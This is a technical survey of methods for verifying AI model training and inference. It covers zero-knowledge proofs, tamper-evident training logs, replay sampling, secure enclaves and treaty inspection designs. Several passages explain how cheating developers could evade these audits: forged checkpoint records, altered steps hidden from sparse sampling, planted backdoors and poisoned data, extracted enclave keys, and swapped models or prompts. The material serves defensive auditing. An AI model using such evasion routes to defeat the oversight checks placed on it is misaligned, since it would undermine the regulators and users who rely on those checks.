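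These newer times cover only the model's main operations, such as matrix products and softmax. They are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, not timings of a complete proof for a real model. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, this would take about half an hour for the largest. The proving time applies to every test, and a single text of 512 tokens is a very small test. If proving time grows in proportion, a thousand such texts would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models, still far less than proving a training run.

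### Committing before the test arrives

A valid proof of a test score is weak evidence of how well a model performs in general if the developer knew the test in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer could engineer the training data so that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored below 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. The zero-knowledge proofs were secure, but the certificate covered only a fixed set of test data.

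*zkLLMPoT* deals with this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule L and the range of scores that would count as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is within the range.

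Because the commitment is binding, the developer can't adjust the weights after seeing the auditor's texts. The auditor still has to choose texts that the developer could not have guessed. If the auditor sends a well-known public benchmark, the developer may have trained on it before committing to the weights.

A language model is usually scored by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the probability is 0.25, the loss is 1.39. *zkLLMPoT* shows that training can have a measurable effect on loss by citing published results in which further training on biomedical text cut the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who accepts only losses below 1.1 could distinguish the model with this further training from the one without it.

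As with any test score, though, the auditor could not tell which biomedical text the developer had used. The name *zkLLMPoT* refers to a proof of training, but the equation includes neither the training procedure nor the training corpus. The paper acknowledges this and warns against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

An auditor could try membership inference, which treats an unusually low loss on a record as a sign that the model has memorised it. *zkLLMPoT* supports such a check, but the signal can be very weak. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check on an image classifier, using 1,000 training images and 1,000 new ones. A random training image had a lower loss than a random new one only 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A language model that has memorised a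 record word for word might give a clearer signal.

Scores are better suited to questions about behaviour, such as fairness. The auditor can choose one set of test cases for women and another for men and define v as the difference between the two losses. If the loss is 0.9 for women and 0.7 for men, the developer has to prove a gap of 0.2. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier fairness audits because some let dishonest providers cheat and others require continuous auditing with real users after deployment. It proposes a framework meant to avoid both problems without disclosing the model.

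A claim of fairness can also be about training. Tan and colleagues cite Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 system for proving confidentially that a developer trained a decision tree fairly. Such a claim depends less on which test cases an auditor picks, because it concerns how the developer built the tree from the training data.

### Bringing the training data into the claim

Test scores can miss faults that show up when an auditor examines the model and its training data together. Tan and colleagues propose a certificate that uses both and is meant to indicate how well a model generalises to data it has not seen.

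The measure is based on sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 1)². Moving w from its best value of 1 to 1.1 raises the loss by 0.01. If the loss were 100(w − 1)², the same move would raise it by 1, so the model would be much sharper. Researchers have found that less sharp models tend to generalise better.

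Measuring sharpness once, on the whole dataset, can be misleading. If the slope of the loss is 5 for one record and −5 for another, the average slope is zero and the model looks flat, even though it is steep for each record separately. Tan and colleagues therefore measure it repeatedly on small batches:

1. A public random seed selects eight records from the committed dataset.
2. The developer measures the sharpness s and the loss ℓ on those records.
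3. The developer changes the weights slightly, using a training method that looks for flat regions.
4. The developer repeats these steps with new batches, for five rounds in total.

The result, called directional sharpness, is the standard deviation of log(s²/ℓ) over the five rounds. It is low if the model stays stable and high if small changes push it into steeper regions. If γ stands for this calculation, the developer proves that

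γ(W, D, seed) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the verifier has chosen.

In a test on 1,152 image models, directional sharpness with these settings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the gap between test loss and training loss, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for older measures of sharpness. Directional sharpness also detected faults that accuracy missed. Tan and colleagues trained one model on clean images and another on a set in which 1% of the images planted a backdoor. Both models had nearly the same test accuracy, but the backdoored one had about 16 times the directional sharpness. This comparison used slightly larger batches and more rounds.

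Proving directional sharpness for the image network VGG-11 would take an estimated 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for proving its full training run. Both figures are extrapolations from the reported speed of Kaizen, the recursive proof-of-training system, not measurements of a new prover. The ratio is plausible because the short proof covers about as much computation as 10 ordinary training steps, while the full run has the equivalent of about 484,000.

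This claim involves only a small part of the training data. Five batches of eight contain at most 40 of the dataset's 50,000 records. The proof shows that the model is stable on those records, but not that it learned from them. A model trained on similar patients elsewhere could be just as stable. As in a full proof of training, the seed has to come after the commitments, or the developer could tune the model on those 40 records.

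The threshold is another weak point. Tan and colleagues suggest that verifiers calibrate it on models of known quality for the same kind of task, since no single value suits all models. Their theory shows that a model is unstable if its sharpness grows exponentially, but steady sharpness does not prove that the model is stable. They also assume that someone has already authenticated the dataset. Otherwise, the developer could commit to records chosen to make the model look good.

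### A signed dataset and a fingerprint of the weights

*ZKPROV*, by Namazi and colleagues, addresses the regulator's original question more directly. It is supposed to show that an answer comes from a model trained on a dataset that the hospital has approved, without the expense of proving the training. It works as follows:

1. The hospital computes the Merkle root of its dataset. It combines the root with an identifier and a list of attributes, such as "cancer" and "female", into a piece of metadata m, and signs m. The signature is σ.
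2. The developer checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model with weights W₀ to get new weights W. It computes the change in the weights, ΔW = W − W₀.
3. The developer generates a list of pseudorandom numbers v, called the challenge vector, for each layer of the model. It multiplies each entry of ΔW by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩.
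4. The developer commits to m, σ, W₀, ΔW and B.

When a user asks a question p and receives an answer a, the developer proves four statements:

- σ is the hospital's valid signature on m.
- The developer derived v by the prescribed method, and B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩.
- ΔW = W − W₀.
- A published hash matches the commitment to m, the question p and the answer a.

None of these statements includes the training algorithm. They represent the dataset only by its Merkle root, which is part of m, so the developer could produce the proof without opening the records. The last statement ties the proof to one question and answer, but it doesn't show that the weights W produced that answer.

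Suppose the base model has two weights, W₀ = (5, 7), and the challenge vector is v = (2, 4). If the developer trains on the hospital's records, the weights become W = (8, 6), so the change is (3, −1) and its inner product with v is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the developer trains on records from somewhere else, the weights become W = (4, 9), so the change is (−1, 2) and the inner product is −1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 6.

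The developer can commit to 6 and prove that it is correct. All four statements are true, so the verifier accepts. The protocol doesn't require B to be 2, because the developer calculates B from whatever weights it has. Random weights would pass too. B works as a fingerprint of the weight change, since two different changes are very unlikely to give the same value, but it doesn't show where the change came from.

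The method of choosing v doesn't help. In the published algorithms, v depends on random numbers that the developer picks for its own commitments to m and σ. Even if the hospital chose v, the developer could compute the inner product with any set of weights.

Namazi and colleagues nevertheless claim that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the approved data, a property they call dataset exposure binding. Their threat model explicitly includes a provider that trains on unauthorised data while claiming to use authorised data. But under their formal definition, an attack succeeds only if the verifier accepts a proof with a signature on metadata that the hospital never signed. This excludes a developer that has a genuine signature but trains on other data. The security proof treats dataset exposure binding as part of soundness and gives no separate argument for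 it.

*ZKPROV* suggests that future work could combine its method with Kaizen to prove that the training ran correctly. This would link the weights to the data, but it would also require the heavy computation that *ZKPROV* was designed to avoid. On its own, *ZKPROV* shows that the developer has the hospital's signature for a particular dataset and has committed to a particular set of weights. This would stop a developer that never obtained a signed dataset, but not one that licensed the records and trained on different ones.

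The reported speed is also hard to interpret. On a laptop, generating a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32. Another table lists the same times for one and three datasets with 8 layers each. A comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. The tests with several datasets used 800,000 parameters per dataset, one ten-thousandth as many as in the 8-billion-parameter model that Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned.

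### Proving training once and asking questions later

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues keep the proof of training but use it for many narrower claims. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to the dataset and trains the model from random or publicly available weights, using a verified source of randomness to decide the order of the records. It proves each update and publishes a commitment to the final weights. After that, an auditor can send any function F, and the developer proves that

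y = F(D, W),

where y is the answer to the auditor's question. The proof uses the same commitments to D and W as the training proof, so the developer can't substitute a different dataset or model.

For a copyright dispute, F could search the dataset for a publisher's works. For a social network, it could test whether a recommender system is suppressing certain posts. The copyright case needs the training proof because, without it, the developer could train on the publisher's books, commit to a different dataset that doesn't contain them, and truthfully prove that the search found nothing.

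Proving the updates required more precise arithmetic than earlier systems for proving a model's outputs. Those systems rounded every division down, so that 8 divided by 3 became 2. In training, where each update is small, such errors can ruin the model. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To divide a by c, the developer finds b and r such that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 8 divided by 3, this is 19 = 6 × 3 + 1, so the answer is 3. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding this way improved accuracy by up to 11%.

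The estimated cost of an audit was as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The models were small by current standards. Proving one update of MobileNet v2, an image network with about 3.5 million parameters, took between 47.5 and 328 seconds for a single image, depending on the precision. Checking each proof took about 10 milliseconds. The developer can reduce the work by freezing some layers, because it then has to prove only the forward pass for them.

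ZkAudit needs only one training proof, so the average cost per question falls as auditors ask more questions. For a large language model, however, that proof would cost as much as any other full proof of training. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data, which is data manipulated to make the model misbehave.

| System | What the proof binds together | Are the training data in the claim? | Reported proving time |
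|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Committed weights and their answers to a test | No | 3 seconds to 46 minutes per answer for small neural networks |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Committed weights and their score on texts chosen afterwards | No | 41 to 131 seconds per text, main operations only |
| Tan and colleagues | Weights, committed data and a limit on directional sharpness | Yes, but at most 40 records | 89 minutes (estimate) |
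| Confidential-PROFITT | A decision tree and the fairness of its training | Yes | – |
| *ZKPROV*, by Namazi and colleagues | A signature on a dataset's metadata; separately, a weight change and its fingerprint | Only as a Merkle root, with no link to the weights | 0.84 to 1.45 seconds, or 122 seconds |
| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Data, training, final weights and the answer to an auditor's question | Yes, in both the training proof and the audit | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image and update |

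## Recording the run and checking samples of it

The narrower proofs either don't cover the training data or, like ZkAudit, depend on a proof of every update. Instead of proving the training, a developer could keep a record of it that nobody can alter afterwards. An auditor would then rerun randomly chosen steps to check whether they give the recorded results, which engineers call replay.

One advantage of this approach is that it slows training much less than generating a proof does. Liao and colleagues found that proving fine-tuning made it roughly a thousand times slower. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that recording and spot-checking the training of a language model with 2 billion parameters made it take at most 1.19 times as long. Replay also checks the developer's own floating-point program, while most proof systems cover an integer copy of the model.

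Auditors can also return to old records after training ends and check them with better software, as Cankaya (2026) notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anyone cheating today would have to guess what auditors will be able to detect years from now.

Spot checks miss some cheating, but they may still deter a developer that wants to stay in business. Cheating loses money on average when the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss exceeds the gain. If a developer would gain $1 million by cheating and lose $50 million if caught, any chance of detection above 2% makes cheating unprofitable.

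### Hash chains, signed logs and blockchains

The simplest tamper-evident record is a hash chain. After each training step, the developer writes an entry containing, for example, the hashes of the batch and of the new weights. It then hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3), and so on.

The latest hash depends on every entry so far and on their order. If the developer changes entry 2, h₂ changes, and so does every hash after it. A developer that keeps the chain to itself can still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. Others can detect the change only if one of them already has a copy of a later hash.

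In a signed transparency log, an independent operator keeps that copy. The operator collects entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs its root and the current time. The public logs of website certificates work this way. An auditor who saved yesterday's root can ask for a short list of hashes showing that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator that has deleted or changed one of those entries cannot produce this list. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the hospital. The regulator and the hospital will detect this only if they compare roots, and the operator's two signatures will then prove the fraud.

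A blockchain replaces the operator with many computers that keep copies of the record and agree on each new block of entries. Every block contains the hash of the previous block. A cheat would have to control a large part of the network to rewrite an old entry.

Either kind of ledger can show that an entry existed by a certain time, that it came after certain other entries, and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot show that the entry is true, so a developer could invent the records or sell a different model from the one recorded without the ledger revealing it.

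For the hospital, a signed log is usually enough, because the regulator can run it or appoint someone to do so. A blockchain is worth its fees and delays mainly if the parties cannot agree on an operator, or if they want a deposit to change hands automatically when an audit fails. *OVIG* uses one for both reasons. It also uses the hash of a later block to choose which parts of the run to audit, so the developer cannot know the choice in advance. An auditor with a signed log could instead draw the sample after the developer has logged its commitments.

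*OVIG* puts little data on the chain, only Merkle roots and the training rules and settings. On a test network, the audit used about 800,000 units of gas, which the network uses to calculate fees, no matter how many checkpoints the developer had saved.

### How many steps to check

Suppose an auditor replays each step with probability q, chooses the steps after the developer has committed to the record, and always recognises an altered step on replay. The chance that k altered steps all escape is then

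(1 − q)ᵏ.

| Altered steps | Escape if 1% of steps are replayed | Escape if 5% are replayed | Escape if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 459 | 1% | Almost never | Almost never |

Spot checks of 1% of steps are therefore unlikely to catch a single altered step, but likely to catch at least one of a few hundred. In a run of 10,000 steps, 459 altered steps make up less than 5% of the training.

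Cankaya uses the same formula. If a share p of the computations is false, n checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one false computation. With 300 checks, an auditor has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its computations. For a developer that falsified 0.1%, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the run, which makes sampling attractive for very large models.

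Some attacks do not grow with the run either. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues, which found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples. Suppose those samples fit into ten steps. An auditor with 3,000 checks can replay 30% of a 10,000-step run, and the attacker escapes about 3% of the time. In a run of a million steps, the same 3,000 checks cover 0.3%, and the attacker escapes 97% of the time. To keep the same chance of catching a fixed number of altered steps, the auditor has to replay the same percentage of the run, so the work grows with the run's length.

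### Forged records

Jia and colleagues introduced the best-known replay scheme, proof-of-learning, in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer saves the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, copies of the weights at different times. The verifier repeats the training between some neighbouring checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close to the saved weights, since two honest runs rarely match exactly.

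Other researchers found ways to forge these records. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that forged records passed the retraining test and that nobody had yet fixed the weakness. Chang, Jiang and colleagues also broke a newer scheme that uses only checkpoint statistics.

In general, a forger who already has the final weights can work backwards, either by choosing starting weights close to the final ones or by inventing data that push the weights in the right direction. If a model has a single weight and each record moves it halfway towards the record's value, a forger can explain a jump from 4 to 7 by inventing a record with the value 10. The permitted difference makes forgery easier, since the invented data only have to bring the weights close enough.

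Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made such forgeries harder by deriving the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here d₁ to dₙ are the records and r is a random number that the developer picks. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the records. The forger in the example no longer knows what the weight will be when the invented record comes up. If the forger changes the record to a better value, the seed and the whole order change too. The developer can still try several values of r and keep the run it likes best, because Choi and colleagues wanted to allow repeated experiments on the same data.

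Their protocol, called Proof-of-Training-Data, also includes a cheap test of whether the developer really used the records it lists. Like membership inference, the test looks for unusually low losses, but it does so right after the model has seen a record, because the effect fades as training continues. The memorisation of a record d at weights W is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d.

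Suppose the average loss on held-out records stays at 3.0, while the loss on one training record falls from 3.0 to 2.8 between two checkpoints. The record's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the developer trained on it in that period. If the developer had made up the second checkpoint, the record's memorisation would not have risen like this.

The same measurements give an upper limit on how many of the listed records the developer skipped. For example, if the rise in memorisation is below a certain level for 10% of the held-out records but only 5% of the listed training records, the developer skipped at most half of the listed records.

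Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. By checking 1% of the data, they could tell honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped only 5% of the data. They also detected a training record that combined two different runs, because the later checkpoints had not memorized the earlier data. The new tests required 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier decides to retrain.

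The memorisation test fails when the developer adds data, because the verifier cannot test records it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual. Retraining the segment revealed the change, and an unusually large jump in the weights indicated which segment to retrain. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without getting caught, so the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

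Their verifier also receives the training data, the weights and the code, and has to keep them secret. This arrangement would not suit a hospital that is not allowed to release its records. They suggest using a secure computer cluster that both sides trust, with only hashes leaving it, but leave the details to future work.

### Why honest runs differ

Forgery would be harder if an honest replay gave exactly the same weights every time. The auditor could then compare hashes instead of allowing small differences that a forger could exploit.

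In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software and seed and the settings meant to make results repeatable. The three models had accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. This order varies between GPUs because each divides a large sum among thousands of threads in a way that depends on the number and size of its processing units. Small delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order. The resulting differences affect only the last digits at first, but they grow over thousands of steps. Developers can force a fixed order on one type of GPU, which usually slows the computation, but two types may still produce different results.

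Rounding does not always remove such small errors. If one GPU computes 7.0001 and another 7.0002, both round to 7. But if they compute 2.4999 and 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the developer train with more digits than the final model needs, round the results regularly and log the direction of rounding in close cases. If the developer computed 2.4999, the log would contain "down", and the auditor, who computed 2.5001, would also round down to 2.

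The developer must log the rounding direction only for results near the halfway point between two rounded values, where the auditor needs it. If the developer logged every direction, the auditor could round to the wrong value. For example, if the developer's GPU computes 2.9999, it rounds up to 3, but an auditor whose GPU computes 3.0001 would get 4 by copying "up".

This method gave identical results on all three types of GPU for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. It also saves storage, because the developer can keep hashes of checkpoints instead of the checkpoints themselves. Proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage to compare the weights at every step. But the rounding logs are large. *OVIG* estimates that the method needs over 1,100 times the storage of OVIG's own approach, which tolerates small differences, and adds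 4.75 times as much computation.

Srivastava and colleagues call their scheme optimistic because clients accept a model by default and ask for an audit only if they become suspicious. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor repeats the training and builds a Merkle tree of its own checkpoints.
2. If its root differs from the developer's, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree, halving the part in dispute each time.
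3. They find two neighbouring checkpoints such that they agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one.
4. A judge repeats only the training between those checkpoints to see who is right.

With 10,000 checkpoints, the search takes about 14 rounds. The judge needs little computing power, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run, which takes about as much computation as training the model again. This full replay would catch even a single altered step. Blockchain systems like Arbitrum and Optimism already use this kind of dispute procedure, and Gensyn's *Verde* applies it to machine learning on networks of untrusted computers.

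Another solution is to let the developer train normally and have the auditor emulate its GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer loses no speed or accuracy, but the auditor has to do the GPU's work on a slower machine, which is more practical for a few sampled steps than for a whole run. Cankaya, who has built a similar emulator for a small language model, says the developer also has to record the hardware type, the software versions, the batch size and how it split the work between chips.

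### Tolerating small differences

*OVIG* allows for differences between honest runs by measuring them first. Before the job starts, someone runs its first steps on several types of GPU and records how far the gradients differ. The limit for later audits is three times the largest differences from this trial. During an audit, a committee repeats an interval of training and calculates the gradients at its own final weights and at the developer's. If the two sets of gradients differ by more than the limit, the developer fails the audit.

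OVIG compares gradients because some parts of the weight update can shrink the effects of cheating. It also checks the whole distribution of differences, since a single total can hide a large change in a few places. In one test, an attacker tried to make Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, give chosen wrong answers while staying within the limits of different checks. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, every attack succeeded against a simple limit on the distance between weights, and none succeeded against OVIG. Against a memorisation test modelled on that of Choi and colleagues, 86% succeeded.

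OVIG wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps before the limit was tripled. When the limit came from a different dataset, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1%, even with the tripling.

These results apply only to the parts of the run that the committee opens. With 2,000 steps per interval, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and a 5% audit opens 25 of them. A developer that cheats in only one interval can alter all 2,000 of its steps and still escape detection 95% of the time. If the committee instead picked 5% of the steps individually, it would almost certainly catch 2,000 altered steps, but the developer would have to save a checkpoint after every step, which would increase storage from 46 gigabytes to 91 terabytes.

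OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation with 5% of the intervals opened and a committee of five. This figure is for training only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters.

OVIG relies on deposits to discourage cheats who might escape the audit. Honest training pays better than cheating if

(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V,

where p is the chance of catching the cheat, η the chance of rejecting an honest developer, R the fee for the job and L the penalty. S is the amount the developer saves by cutting corners, and V is what it gains from cheating successfully. For its test job, OVIG puts the required deposit at about $493 with a 5% audit and $2,436 with a 1% audit.

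The deposit rises steeply if the developer has more to gain. With p at 5% and η at 0.5%, a backdoor worth $1 million to the developer would require a deposit of about $21 million. The parties would also have to guess how much the backdoor is worth.

OVIG assumes that most committee members are honest, and it gives them the data they need to repeat the training. It does not keep those data private, so a hospital could not use it in its present form for patient records.

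### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, has the developer do the replays on its own computers and gives the verifier a signed record. A special program runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

1. It hashes the batch and the optimiser's state and computes a short summary of the weights, called a sketch.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and a hash of the new optimiser state.
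3. It derives a random number from these entries and a secret, and replays the step if the number falls in the lowest 1%.
4. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and links the entry to the previous one in a hash chain.

The sketch is needed because hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long. A simple sketch of the three weights 0.5, 2 and 1 would be their sum, 3.5. To keep the sum the same, a cheat would have to change at least two weights, for example by adding 0.1 to one and subtracting 0.1 from another. The real sketch multiplies each row of weights by a fixed random matrix, which gives several weighted sums per row. If there are *l* sums, a cheat has to change at least *l* + 1 of that row's weights to leave them all the same.

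Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two H100 GPUs, it increased training time for the largest model by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In tests with altered training data, detection rates almost exactly matched the sampling formula's predictions. They also tried to change a model's behaviour on chosen texts while preserving its sketch, and they could detect every attempt from the sketch.

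The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these tests suggest. During a replay, the program checks the sketch and the full optimiser state, but it records only one randomly chosen weight for the verifier. Suppose a cheat edits 1,000 of 2 billion weights directly and leaves the sketch and the optimiser state intact. The proof then guarantees only a 5 in a billion chance of catching the edit, which is 1% times the chance of picking one of the edited weights. Swapping a batch is riskier for the cheat, because it normally also changes the optimiser's running averages. When those averages change, the proof guarantees a 1% chance of detection per step, as in the sampling formula.

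A developer could also restart the run until the random replays miss its cheating. To prevent this, each run has a registration number that is valid for one attempt, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that a cheating developer would need about 100 complete training runs to avoid detection. That is roughly right if the developer alters 459 steps, but a developer who alters only one step avoids detection on the first attempt 99% of the time.

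The greatest weakness is the program that signs the record, because it runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate its code to hide the signing keys, and they assume the developer cannot extract, imitate or modify it. A developer that extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never happened. Their security proof allows for a stronger alternative, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly, but the speeds they report are for the obfuscated version.

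The verifier needs the starting weights, the optimiser's starting state and the final model, but not the training program. With these it can check that particular texts, such as the questions in a benchmark, were absent from the recorded training. It also needs the data itself to confirm the full list of training data. The record contains a hash of every short passage so that verifiers can search for texts, but these hashes also let anyone with the record test guesses about its contents.

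### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could do the job of the obfuscated program in hardware. It isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of what code ran. The hospital could send encrypted records to an enclave, the developer could train the model inside it, and the regulator could check the signature. Nobody but the hospital would see the records. The signed statement would cover every step of the training, so nobody would need to replay samples or account for rounding differences.

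Nvidia's H100 GPUs already offer this kind of protection, with some loss of speed. Enclaves can support other kinds of audit. Cankaya describes a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model inside an enclave reads private files and answers only true, false, unsure or error.

All of this depends on the manufacturer, which vouches for the chips whose signatures a verifier should accept. Each chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, so the verifier has to trust the chip's design, the factory and the protection of the keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, since the attacker can then sign statements about code that never ran. *OVIG* cites recent research showing that AI workloads in enclaves can still be vulnerable to attacks on the processor and the host computer.

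An enclave may be the most practical option for a hospital and a regulator that already trust the manufacturer's chips, especially if they also keep a log and replay some steps elsewhere. Rival governments are less likely to accept it. Cankaya doubts that commercial manufacturers could keep out foreign intelligence services, let alone refuse their own governments. Researchers have built a flaw into a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see with an electron microscope.

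### Inspection without a trusted chip

Cankaya's design is for an AI agreement between countries such as the United States and China, neither of which would trust a chip made by the other. The prover is the country that runs the data centre, and the verifier is the country that wants to check it. The design combines hashing, random sampling and replay with physical security:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables, hash it in small groups and send only the hashes to the verifier.
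2. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what each part contains.
3. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre.
4. At least three separate computers in the room repeat the computation. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. If the computers agree, only a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

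Both countries need to trust only simple optical parts, which they can inspect under a microscope. For example, a splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the prover a copy of everything a tap sends to the verifier. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

The fast AI chips that run the replay do not have to be trustworthy either. A simple, secure computer gives them the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result. Without that result, a manipulated chip cannot fake a match and has to do the computation.

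The design is better suited to monitoring a model's answers than its training. The taps normally cover the links that carry prompts and responses, which have relatively little traffic. During training, chips exchange far more data with one another. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or sample its fastest internal links, and engineers are still studying whether taps can do either reliably at a reasonable cost.

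A check can fail even when nobody cheated, for example because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or the replay software mishandled an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but sampling will deter nobody if the prover can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya says the parties should test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

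The draft invites criticism, and some of the equipment does not exist yet, including a hardware filter, built without software, that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. The isolated room is also a risk because the verifier's computers inside it handle the prover's weights and training data. Cankaya's second option is to replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled computations once such proofs are efficient enough, so that the verifier's computers would never handle the weights or training data.

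## Proving that an answer came from the recorded model

A doctor who uses the diagnostic model sends a question to the developer's server and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights. Even if the developer has proved every step of the training, she can't tell from the text whether the certified weights produced it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money without customers noticing. It could run a smaller model, skip layers, cut the context short, reduce the hidden reasoning or return a stored answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service could also swap in a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the reply, and that output quality is an unreliable way to detect either.

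Replay is little help to the doctor because rerunning her question requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, and Song notes that customers of a closed model never have all of these. A proof of inference lets her check the answer without the weights.

### What the proof has to state

For a language model, the statement has to contain more than a committed model, an input and an output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for models with public weights, writes it as

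(C_W, policy, x, y, n).

C_W is the commitment to the weights, x the prompt and y the answer. The policy says how the model picks its words and when it stops. The last item, n, is a nonce, a fresh random number from the user. The exchange works like this:

1. The provider commits to the weights once and publishes C_W where everyone sees the same value, for example in a signed log.
2. The user sends x and n.
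3. The provider returns y and a proof that the weights in C_W produce y from x under the policy.
4. The user checks the proof against the published C_W.

The user must not accept a commitment that arrives with the answer, because the provider could commit to a cheaper model and truthfully prove that this model produced the answer.

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, but the prover can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model together in a single pass. This pass gives the model's prediction at every position, and the proof shows that each token of the answer agrees with the prediction for its position. The arithmetic is the same as in the forward half of a training step, so sumcheck and lookups handle it as before.

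Many services pick the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and the proof has to cover that choice. Suppose three candidate words have weights 5, 3 and 2. *Sable* derives the random draw from a hash of the nonce, the commitment, the prompt and the policy. If the draw falls 64% of the way through its range, the prover multiplies 0.64 by the total weight of 10 and rounds 6.4 down to 6. The first word covers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7 and the third 8 to 9, so the answer has to use the second word. Without this check, the provider could always pick the candidate that names its sponsor's drug. The provider could still refuse to answer until a nonce gives a draw it likes, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

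A provider can also change an answer's meaning by cutting it short, even though the model chose every remaining token. For example, "The growth is probably benign, but you need a biopsy" means something else if it stops after "benign". *Sable* therefore requires the answer to end with the model's own stop token or at the agreed maximum length.

Providers also put hidden instructions in front of the user's question. An instruction to play down side effects would alter the answer without changing the weights. In *Sable*, the user must see the whole prompt and rejects any proof over text whose beginning is hidden. Song instead has the provider commit to its hidden prompts along with the weights, which keeps the prompts secret but prevents the provider from using a different one undetected.

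These proofs do not hide the prompt from the provider. *NanoZK* (2026) states that its proofs can hide the weights and the prompt from an auditor, but the provider reads the prompt in plain text, as in any cloud service.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

In 2024, ZKML translated models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM, from the same year, instead used protocols made for language models. It could prove inferences by models with up to 13 billion parameters, at about 15 minutes per inference according to the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*. In 2025, zkGPT proved an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

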